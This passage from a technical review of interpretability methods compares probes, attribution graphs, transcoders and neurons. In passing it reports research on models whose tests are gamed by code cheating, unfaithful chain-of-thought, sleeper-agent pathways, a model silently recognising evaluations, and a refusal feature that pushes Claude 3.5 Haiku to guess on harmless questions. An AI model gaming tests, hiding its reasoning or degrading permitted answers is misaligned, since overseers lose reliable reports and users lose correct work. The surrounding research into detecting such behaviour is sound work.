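Suppose feature A contributes 9 to the probe's score and 1 to the token's, feature B contributes 7 to both, and feature C contributes 1 to the probe's and 9 to the token's. If each graph keeps only features that contribute 5 or more, the probe's graph contains A and B, and the token's graph contains B and C. Removing A, the probe-only feature, lowers the probe's score by 9 and the token's by 1. Removing C, the token-only feature, lowers the probe's score by 1 and the token's by 9. Almost any two targets would give this result, even two that had nothing to do with concepts, because the features were selected for mattering to one target and not the other.

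The probe's depth can add to the effect. Gemma's truthfulness probe reads layer 14 of 26, so features in later layers can change the output token but not the probe's score.

Contributions in an attribution graph are estimates made with attention frozen, and ablation could have shown them to be wrong. They held up well for toxicity but less well for truthfulness on Gemma, perhaps because the features that pruning removes can together account for up to a fifth of the influence on the token. The ablations are therefore decent evidence that the graphs identify features that matter for their targets, but much weaker evidence that models separate "knowing" from "saying".

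Palit and colleagues compared the three groups only with the intact model. Removing equal numbers of random active features would show how unusual it is for the token to survive. Tracing a probe trained on shuffled labels would show how large a split appears for a meaningless concept.

The prompts also limit the conclusion. The word that follows "The capital of Japan is Osaka" does not indicate whether the statement is true, so the model may not need to use truthfulness to predict it. A better test would use a prompt where the next token depends on the probed concept.

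### What the graphs showed about the probes

CTA may be more useful for finding out what a probe has learned. In Gemma, the features present in a prompt's graph predicted the toxicity probe's score with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. Two features from the first layer contributed most, one that responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity and one that responds to expletives and slurs. The probe therefore seems to depend heavily on offensive words, which are exactly what differs between the two sentences in each pair. Palit and colleagues had hoped that the pairs would isolate an intent to harm, since both sentences have the same topic.

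The expletive feature also shows how uncertain such labels are. It appeared in 87 of 100 graphs for film reviews, with nearly the same activation on positive and negative reviews. The researchers interpret it in those graphs as a marker of how people write about films, so at least one of the two descriptions must be incomplete.

The reasoning probe may have learned the form of the questions. A feature that responds to choices such as "formal or casual" appeared in the graphs of 71 multi-step questions and no trivia questions. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) documents an extreme case, in which probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning perfectly, but differences in task format explained the whole result.

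Palit and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph predicts the probe's accuracy. They took 35 measurements of each graph, such as how densely it is connected and how much a few features dominate it, and averaged them over 100 prompts for each concept and layer. A model trained on these averages predicted the accuracy of held-out probes on Gemma with a rank correlation of 0.91 and explained 84 per cent of the variance. A baseline that used only each layer's average accuracy had a correlation of 0.08.

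That baseline is weaker than it should be, because some concepts are easier to decode than others at every layer. Once the researchers subtracted each concept's average accuracy, layer alone reached 0.59 and the graph measurements 0.93. Overlap between neighbouring layers may also help the predictor. From the middle layers on, a prompt's graphs at adjacent layers share about 90 per cent of their features, and the test held out single layers, so the training data often included almost the same graph. On Gemma, however, correlations were 0.93 to 0.95 when the researchers held out all the sentiment or all the reasoning probes. On Llama, subtracting each concept's average accuracy reduced the correlation from 0.81 to 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero, and correlations for held-out concepts ranged from −0.74 to 0.48.

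### A task where the token is the verdict

In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues published a test in which the next token does depend on the concept. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and compared its scores for "True" and "False". Their probe, a truth direction from earlier work, still separated true statements from false ones at layer 20 with an AUC of 0.98.

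They split the probe's score into contributions from SAE features. A feature with activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ), where w is the probe's direction. They ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction lines up with the probe's. They also ranked them by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's output score for "True" minus its score for "False", averaged over the statements. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, but that is about 20 times the 0.6 expected by chance.

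The researchers then ablated equal numbers of shared, probe-only and random features. Removing 16 shared features flipped the answer on 13 per cent of statements, compared with 6 per cent for 16 probe-only features and 1 per cent for 16 random ones. Removing 54 shared features flipped 27 per cent. Every output remained a valid "True" or "False". When the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12.2 per cent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 per cent.

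### Gradient alone, and activation

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the shared features did better only because they came from a ranking based on the model's output, by ablating the top 16 features of the gradient ranking alone. They also tried a set that took activation into account, training a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, using each feature's full contribution, fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

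| Set of 16 features | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask (probe direction and activation) | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The gradient set did no better than the probe set, so the output's sensitivity to a feature doesn't by itself explain the shared features' advantage. Both rankings ignore how active a feature is. Removing a feature with w·d = 2 changes nothing if it is never active, while a feature with w·d = 0.5 and an activation of 6 contributes 3. The same applies to gradients, but the comparison doesn't include a set chosen by gradient times activation, the usual attribution score.

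The mask flipped more answers than any other set, although it used only the probe and the activations, with no information about the model's answers. Only 3 of its features were among the top 16 in the probe ranking. The features that contribute most to the probe's actual score therefore do affect this model's answers, but the probe's weights alone don't identify them. Tiwari and colleagues say this in their conclusion, though their title, *Decodability is Not Causality*, suggests a wider gap. CTA also multiplies by activation, so its graphs would be a natural way to choose the probe's features on this task.

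The researchers also removed the probe's whole direction, as in amnesic probing. This flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction matters, but most answers stayed the same without it at this layer. Removing the 16 shared features flipped 12.1 per cent, so the researchers argue that these features account for two-thirds of the effect. But that ablation barely changed the probe's score, so the shared features probably influence the answer mostly through parts of their directions that the probe doesn't read.

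The flips are also weak evidence about deception. In one run on 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the intact model had answered "True" 710 times. Removing the features made the model more likely to answer "False", whether or not that was correct, and its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to 33 per cent.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to apply the method to a probe in Qwen3-8B for code that cheats on its tests, but the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent of the probe's score, too little for the method to proceed. Removing the probe's top features flipped about a third of its predictions when the probe was run on the reconstruction, but almost none when it was run on the real activation. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction would have credited those features with a signal that the SAE mostly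 does not capture.

### Graphs as input to a classifier

A classifier can also take attribution graphs as input instead of activations. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026; first released in October 2025) describes Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), which uses these graphs to detect errors in chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out on its way to an answer.

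They replaced the MLP blocks of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with transcoders and built a graph at the last token of each step. They summarized each graph as a list of numbers, including how many features were active at each layer, how strong the activations were, how densely the nodes were connected and how confident the model was in its next token. They trained a classifier made of many small decision trees to predict from these numbers whether the step was wrong. The table gives the AUC on three kinds of problem.

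| Method | True/false logic | Arithmetic | School word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Best method using only the output scores | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Best method tracking activations across layers | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Linear probe | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| MLP probe | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

CRV did best in every comparison, by a wide margin on arithmetic, but that doesn't make it a practical monitor. To catch 95 per cent of the arithmetic errors, it has to flag 37 per cent of the correct steps. Because only 1.2 per cent of the steps are wrong, that means about 32 false alarms for each error caught. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and say it requires too much computation for routine use.

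The patterns CRV learned were also specific to each kind of problem. On the word problems, a classifier trained on arithmetic had an AUC of 0.57, and one trained on logic had an AUC of 0.44, worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds together worked about as well as training on each separately, except on logic, where the AUC fell to 0.65.

### The probes it beat

An AUC of 0.53 to 0.56 is suspiciously low for a probe. Zhao and colleagues tried every layer, and for both logic and word problems the best was layer 0, the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything. A probe at that layer uses embeddings averaged over the step, which roughly indicate which words the step contains. Either later layers hold no linearly readable sign of an error, or the probes failed to learn it.

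The second explanation is plausible for logic, where only 0.2 per cent of steps were wrong. The linear probe had 4,096 weights to fit and only about 200 training examples of errors, whereas CRV's classifier had far fewer numbers to fit. Logistic regression on the graph measurements did about as well as the decision trees, so the type of classifier was not the reason. Reducing the activations to their principal components first, as Kantamneni and colleagues did for one of their baselines, would have made the comparison fairer.

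Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) found independent evidence that this task is hard for probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, they tested probes on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. No single probe located the failing step more accurately than a rule that used only the length of the reasoning.

The CRV comparison also lacks a baseline that uses only a step's position in the solution. Zhao and colleagues kept each solution only up to its first error, so a wrong step is always the last one kept, and a graph's size may partly reflect how much text comes before the step. CRV still outperformed the other methods when they compared arithmetic problems with the same number of operations, so problem length probably doesn't explain all of its advantage, but a step's position could still contribute.

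It is also unclear how much the tracing contributes. On arithmetic, removing the measurements of how the graph is connected lowered the AUC only from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing the measurements of individual features' activity and influence lowered it to 0.88. Researchers could calculate some of the feature measurements, such as the number of active features and their strength, from the transcoders without tracing. The baselines did not include an ordinary classifier on transcoder activations, which would show whether the graph adds anything.

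Zhao and colleagues connected the graphs to the model's behaviour in two examples. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 14 by 7 before adding the other 7. CRV flagged this step, and the researchers found a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other example, they corrected an error by strengthening a multiplication feature. These interventions show that the features can affect the model's answers, but two chosen examples don't show how often such repairs work.

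Later studies have extended the method but have not settled how it compares with probes. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used graphs to detect written reasoning that does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They traced only selected tokens, which cut memory use by about half. CRV ran out of memory on two of their four datasets. On a third, made up of algebra problems, CRV's accuracy was 63 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for a language model that judged the written text and 77 per cent for their own method. They did not compare their method with a linear probe.

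In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a graph classifier to label answers based on retrieved documents as right or wrong. They compared it only with the model's own yes-or-no judgement of its answer, which it beat by about 11.5 per cent on average. The graphs suggested that wrong answers come from attending to the documents before the model has processed the question properly. To test this, the team shifted attention from the documents to the question in the early layers and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later ones. Accuracy on 667 questions rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent.

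## Transcoders and neurons judged by probing and by circuits

The nodes of an attribution graph are usually transcoder features, although the MLP blocks that transcoders imitate already have their own units, called neurons. Researchers moved away from neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined what transcoders add. They compared the two kinds of unit by probing and by how well they account for a model's output, and found that neither was consistently better.

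In most current models, a neuron's activation has the form

a = σ(g)·u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the block's input and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron adds a times a fixed vector to the block's output. If a is negative, it adds the opposite vector, so Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They also keep only the strongest activations at each token, between 32 and 128 of them, and set the rest to zero. This makes the neurons about as sparse as transcoder features.

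### 113 tasks and 1,500 word pairs

On the 113 probing tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, probes that read a single neuron had a higher average AUC than probes that read a single transcoder feature. This held in all eight models tested, by margins of 0.01 to 0.07. With 16 units per probe, the margin shrank to between 0.01 and 0.03. On Gemma 3 4B, the best neuron won on 70 tasks, lost on 18 and roughly tied on the rest. (The researchers picked the best layer for each task by its test score, which flatters both sides.)

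AUC may favour neurons because their activations produce fewer ties, which has little to do with concepts. Suppose a feature is active on half of the positive texts and on none of the negative ones. The other positive texts tie with the negative ones at zero, so the feature's AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A neuron with at least a small activation on every text has no such ties. The paper describes the neurons in this test as thresholded in one place and as dense in another, so it is unclear how much of their lead comes from having fewer ties.

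Transcoder features did better on tasks about particular pairs of words. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore built a larger test from 1,500 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, half of the examples contained the pair, a quarter only the first word and a quarter only the second. In Gemma 3 4B, a single transcoder feature had an average AUC of 0.96 to 0.99, depending on the layer, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for a single neuron. Probes using eight neurons reached 0.98 to 0.99, and the average of 0.988 that the paper quotes for neurons is consistent with these probes.

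The researchers then took the best single unit for each pair and looked up the web text on which it was most active. That text contained the pair 75.6 per cent of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons.

### A high score without a unit for the concept

Suppose neuron A is active when the previous word is "social" and neuron B is active when the current word is "security".

| Text | A | B | A + B |
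|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| national security | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social media | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A probe that adds the two activations has an AUC of 1, although neither neuron responds specifically to the pair. Neuron A alone has an AUC of 0.75, because its activation is higher on the positive examples than on the "national security" examples but the same as on the "social media" ones.

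A single neuron can also have a perfect score without being specific to the pair. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on "pension", 2 on "social security" and 1 on the near misses. Its AUC is 1 because the test contains only the pair and the near misses, but looking up its strongest examples would show that they are all about pensions.

That check is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem. On Qwen 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that had similar AUCs on the word pairs. One found features whose strongest example contained the pair in 21.7 per cent of cases, and the other in 2.6 per cent. Because the model was the same, the difference came from how they trained the transcoders. They say they are uncertain how far the original model represents such features.

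### Copying a block's output, or the model's

Transcoders are meant to replace MLP blocks, so Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the blocks with each kind of unit and measured reconstruction and output match. Reconstruction is how closely the replacement copies the block's output vector. Output match is how close the altered model's next-token probabilities are to the original's.

A replacement can do well on squared error and badly on preserving the prediction, or the reverse. Suppose a block outputs (3, 10) and later layers read only the first coordinate. Replacing the output with (3, 0) gives a squared error of 100 but leaves the prediction intact, while replacing it with (2, 10) gives a squared error of only 1 but changes the prediction.

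In Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons at first did badly on both reconstruction and output match, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. The neurons' reconstruction was worse than always outputting the average vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction to the pruned output. With it, the neurons matched the model's output better than the transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the blocks much less accurately. Further corrections improved reconstruction but not output match, so part of what a transcoder learns to copy seems to make little difference to the model's predictions. But the comparison favours the neurons, because the correction was trained directly to improve output match and the transcoders apparently had no such fine-tuning.

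Neurons did less well as nodes in attribution graphs. A graph's replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the output through features without passing through error nodes. On 30 prompts, neuron graphs of a practical size scored lower than graphs built from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders, but not lower than those built from TopK transcoders.

### What changes when the transcoder is retrained

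Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 to those of the same neuron. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 8.9 per cent of a Gemma Scope transcoder but accounted for 63.8 per cent of its activity. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40 per cent of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders.

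The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features that closely matched within each pair. With 32,000 features, about 94 per cent of neuron features had a match in the other transcoder, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. With a million features, the figures were about 91 per cent and 1 per cent.

They also compared how the transcoder and the MLP block respond to small changes in the input, using a score where 1 means identical response patterns. A Gemma Scope transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, and its other features alone scored about 0.05.

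A researcher who interprets one of those other features in an attribution graph may therefore be describing an accident of one training run. This is a serious problem for graphs in early layers, where neuron features are scarcer. But two transcoders can divide the same information differently, so a feature without a match may still be meaningful. The retraining figures also come from TopK transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that in JumpReLU transcoders, which use a different activation function, a substantial number of features recurred without being neuron features, and they did not investigate why. Their test of small input changes also does not cover larger interventions.

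Transcoder features also seem to represent some concepts more specifically than neurons do. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons were active, but each had several meanings and none was specific to red. Some transcoder features combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red. For addition in Llama 3.1 8B, however, only neuron features had strong effects. Ablating their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

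### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already traced circuits through neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. This seems to conflict with the results of Marks and colleagues, whose neuron circuits were many times larger than their feature circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the newer result holds in some settings and with appropriate attribution. Circuit size evidently depends on how researchers attribute the output as well as on the units they choose.

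Goodfire, an interpretability company, made a broader case for neurons in late 2026. That October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. The team also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. A judge model could use a description to tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron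 would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is an easy contrast. In a harder test, the team used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with the simulated values undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needed per token when loss was allowed to rise by 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's own model needed 12 per cent, not 7.8, once the ranking included an always-active expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. These counts cover everything a model computes at a token, so a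 complete account of the model could not use far fewer neurons, though the circuit for a single answer could.

Some neurons look muddled only because researchers have described them by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

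A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons as safety tools. Neurons selected without labels usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. They steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. So units can be worse than an ordinary classifier at detection and still be useful for controlling the output, as defenders of learned features had suggested about SAEs. But steering shows only that a neuron's vector can change the output. A circuit claim also needs evidence that the model uses the neuron that way on ordinary text.

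### Two circuits for one behaviour

If neurons and transcoder features both give usable graphs of the same output, which graph shows the model's circuit? There may be no single answer, even when the units are fixed. Take the XOR problem again, with inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, in a model that solves it twice:

p = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

q = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = min(1, p + q)

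Both p and q are 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The neurons in p compare the inputs, and the neurons in q count them. If a researcher sets either circuit's neurons to zero, the other circuit still gives the right output every time. Both circuits have perfect faithfulness scores, but they suggest different accounts of how the model works.

A second test, removing p from the intact model, leaves the output unchanged, so something else must also be producing it. This is why Gao wants circuits to be necessary as well as sufficient. In this model the right answer is to report both circuits and treat the redundancy as a finding about the model. Real models may well be redundant in this way, since Shone and Dunlap had to change so many neurons to disturb a fact. But nobody can try every subset of a large model's parts, so a researcher who has found one good circuit can't be sure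 there isn't another.

A method can also score well even if it would find something plausible in any network. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named this problem after a 2009 experiment that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to social emotions, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues point out that probing, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

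An untrained network is a useful control for circuits, as it was for probes. Ablation can correctly identify which neurons affect an untrained network's output, so the control casts doubt on how people interpret those neurons rather than on whether they have an effect.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

In the XOR model, p got its perfect score with the other neurons set to zero. Marks and colleagues set them to their averages instead. Over the four inputs, the average values of q's neurons make q equal to 0.5, so the output becomes min(1, p + 0.5). The output is still 1 when it should be 1, but it is now 0.5 when it should be 0. This halves the gap between the two cases, so a faithfulness score based on that gap falls from 1 to 0.5 for the same circuit.

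Both scores are valid. Setting q's neurons to zero tests whether p's neurons can do the task when q's output nothing, while setting them to their averages tests how well p's neurons do it when q's output a constant, although q is never 0.5 in this model. A score therefore means little without a description of the ablation, and a circuit that holds up under several kinds of ablation is better supported than one tested with only one.

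The pruned neurons in Gemma 3 4B are an example of how much this can matter. When the weaker neurons were simply set to zero, the remaining ones looked useless until Shabalin and Piotrowski added their linear correction. They think a normalisation step after each block was probably responsible.

### Pathways that ordinary text leaves unused

Circuit researchers sometimes read connections directly from a model's weights, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with transcoders. A large weight between two features suggests that one influences the other, but the two may never be active on the same text, in which case the interaction never happens. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections. They call a weight between interpretable parts an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful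 to the model's behaviour. Such weights can arise because many features share the residual stream's limited dimensions. The same group had earlier found that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

An attribution graph for one prompt mostly avoids this error because it multiplies each weight by the feature's actual activation. Interventions can bring the error back. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for French texts and 0 for English ones, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but if it were nonzero, the model would add 4 times its value to the output.

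Now suppose a researcher patches the direction (1, 1) from a French run into an English one. The French activation is (1, 0), so its component along that direction is (0.5, 0.5). The English activation is (0, 0), so the patched activation is (0.5, 0.5) and the output rises by 2. But the patch has given the second coordinate a value that no real text produces, so the rise doesn't show that the model uses the French direction.

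One way to catch this mistake is to patch the whole French activation into the English run. This gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, and it is suspicious when part of an activation has a larger effect than all of it. Using the difference between the average French and English activations would have avoided the mistake, because that difference is also (1, 0). Searching for the direction with the largest effect is riskier, because it favors directions that produce this kind of mistake.

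The planning experiments differ in how much they risk pushing the model into states it never reaches by itself. Ma and Rui patched in whole activations from real prompts, so the model had at least produced each patched activation. Hanna and Ameisen strongly amplified some rhyme features and reversed others, which may have created such states. Their ablations of planning features carry less risk, since those features are often inactive anyway.

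A dormant pathway can still matter for safety. A sleeper agent's bad behaviour is dormant on nearly all text, and it would be valuable to find the pathway behind it before the trigger appears. An intervention that activates the pathway shows what the model could do, but to explain what the model did on a given prompt, researchers need evidence that the pathway was active on that prompt.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

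Anthropic had developed attribution graphs as part of a long-term effort to understand models' mechanisms completely. Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted over the previous year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

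Lindsey acknowledges that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but much of his argument is about urgency. Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems, and such investigations often depend on what a model was computing when it acted. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. These are reasons to put other work first, but they don't show that circuit tracing gives wrong answers about the behaviours it has been used to study.

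Lindsey considers tools that translate activations into text more tractable, and Anthropic's production monitors increasingly rely on them, though the team does not yet trust them as a main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the language model describes an activation in text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions.

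This is closer to probing than to circuit attribution, because a description can mention information that the model never uses. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

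## How to defend a method against a negative probing result

When a method built on learned features loses a probing test, its defenders often reply that it was never meant for probing. This is sometimes true, but the same reply could excuse any loss, so it is unconvincing until they say what the method is for and what result would count against it.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

Saying that a model "represents" a concept can mean several different things. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could read about half as claiming more than the evidence supported. They add that verbs such as "encodes" may just be a habit of the field, so the finding is about wording and does not show how many results are false.

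| Claim | Evidence it needs | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is present | A probe succeeds on the trained model but not on random labels or an untrained network | A nonlinear probe read disc colours from Othello-GPT but not from its untrained copy |
| The method detects it in new data | High accuracy on other sources, languages or disguises | The "living room" feature's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.64 in French |
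| The model uses it | Changing it affects the output more than a matched control change does | Erasing parts of speech hurt BERT far more than erasing random directions |
| The model uses it by this route | Changing only the proposed route has the effect | Probes found rhymes at the newline in several models, but patching there worked in only one of four |
| The method is useful against baselines | It beats the best simple method, or nearly matches it and has some other advantage | SAE probes brought no overall gain on 113 tasks |

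A method can fail one test and pass another. For example, a feature that misses half of all harmful prompts is a poor detector, but it may still cause refusals on the prompts where it is active.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the limits of a successful intervention. Changing some activations may change how often a model refuses under the tested conditions, but that doesn't show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. The researchers consider it hardest to establish what would have happened on one particular prompt. This seems easier for a neural network than for a patient in a drug trial, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, though they still have to decide what to hold fixed.

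A researcher who relies on probing alone could overlook the pathway that a model uses for a task. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on text-only puzzles, such as following directions across a grid. Both models have one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them. Probes could read spatial information in the understanding pathway, but removing it there did not specifically harm spatial reasoning. Removing a single direction from the generation pathway lowered accuracy on spatial puzzles by 16.8 points more than on symbolic ones in one model, and by 8.0 points more in the other.

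### One feature and 129 questions

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied a behaviour where these claims diverge. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. They then preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer. Accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent (62 questions), about what guessing would give. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

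One explanation is that the harmful context changed which answer the model took to be correct. Goel and colleagues tested this with "correct answer" features like those Kamath and colleagues had found in their work on attention. These features were less active when the harmful statement was present, but they still favoured the right option in 93 per cent of cases.

The attention heads that normally bring forward the right letter often attended more to the wrong option. This ruled out the alternative explanation that the heads kept working and some later part of the model reversed the answer.

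The researchers then looked for pairs of features that lowered these heads' attention scores. One feature stood out at the attending token. In general text, it is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative, so they called it "refuse and redirect". It lowered attention to tokens with features for harmful phrases. In a typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" features.

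The mechanism seems to disturb the heads' attention without singling out the right answer. That would explain why accuracy fell to about 50 per cent rather than zero, which is what a model that always chose the wrong option would score.

Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent, which recovers most of the loss:

(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) = 0.87

The result was the same when it was suppressed only where it influenced what some middle-layer heads attended to, which is good evidence for the proposed route. It would also be useful to know whether the 7 per cent of questions that steering did not fix are the ones where the "correct answer" features favoured the wrong option.

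The evidence for the harm features is weaker. Suppressing them on the right option did not consistently restore the answer, as it should if they drive attention away from that option. Strengthening them on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but this required steering at more layers and at earlier ones. The refusal feature also interacted with parts of the activations that the learned features did not capture.

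Other rows of the table are unresolved. The evidence that the right answer was present comes from learned features, with no trained probe or random-label control. The researchers found and tested the refusal feature on the same 129 questions, so its effect on new ones is unknown. They do not report steering with random features, though a random feature would be unlikely to raise accuracy by 45 points. They also do not compare their method with a simple baseline, such as telling the model to answer correctly or subtracting the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

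### What a probe or a circuit would have shown alone

A probe trained to find the right option would probably have succeeded, since a few learned features already did. It would have shown that information about the right answer was still present after the harmful statement, but not whether the heads were failing to attend to that answer or a later layer was reversing it. A probe for harmful intent would probably have succeeded too, but it would have shown even less, because the harmful statement is in the prompt.

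In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) trained a probe only on questions that agree with common sense, then tested it on questions whose premises contradict common sense, for example that smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe recovered the answer that the premises supported at least 96.9 per cent of the time in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. This gap shows that a wrong answer need not mean the information is missing, but it doesn't explain why the models answered wrongly.

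If Goel and colleagues had only traced Haiku's wrong answers backwards, an ordinary attribution graph would have led them to the heads that attended to the wrong option. It could not have shown how the refusal feature affected those heads, because it freezes attention. The extended method could have traced that effect, but the finding would have remained a hypothesis without steering. A graph of the wrong letter might also have pruned away the "correct answer" features, since they would have contributed little to that letter. A reader could then have concluded that the harmful statement changed which answer the model represented as correct.

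Suppose someone shows that an ordinary linear probe detects harmful prompts better than the refusal feature does. Suppressing the feature would still restore accuracy to 93 per cent, so the result would be evidence against using the feature as a detector, but not against its effect on these answers.

### How much should one lost test change a belief?

Most cases are less clear than this one, because the lost test has some bearing on the claim and people disagree about how much. Bayes' rule can show what they disagree about. Call a dictionary of features "good" if it captures the model's computation and "bad" if it does not. After a probe built on its features loses to an ordinary linear probe,

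P(good | loss) = P(good) · P(loss | good) / [P(good) · P(loss | good) + P(bad) · P(loss | bad)]

In an example with invented numbers, someone starts at even odds that a dictionary is good, and thinks a bad one would lose 95 per cent of the time and a good one 70 per cent. After a loss, the probability that the dictionary is good is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.475), or about 42 per cent.

| Chance that a good dictionary loses | Belief after a loss | Belief after a win |
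|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 86% |
| 20% | 17% | 94% |

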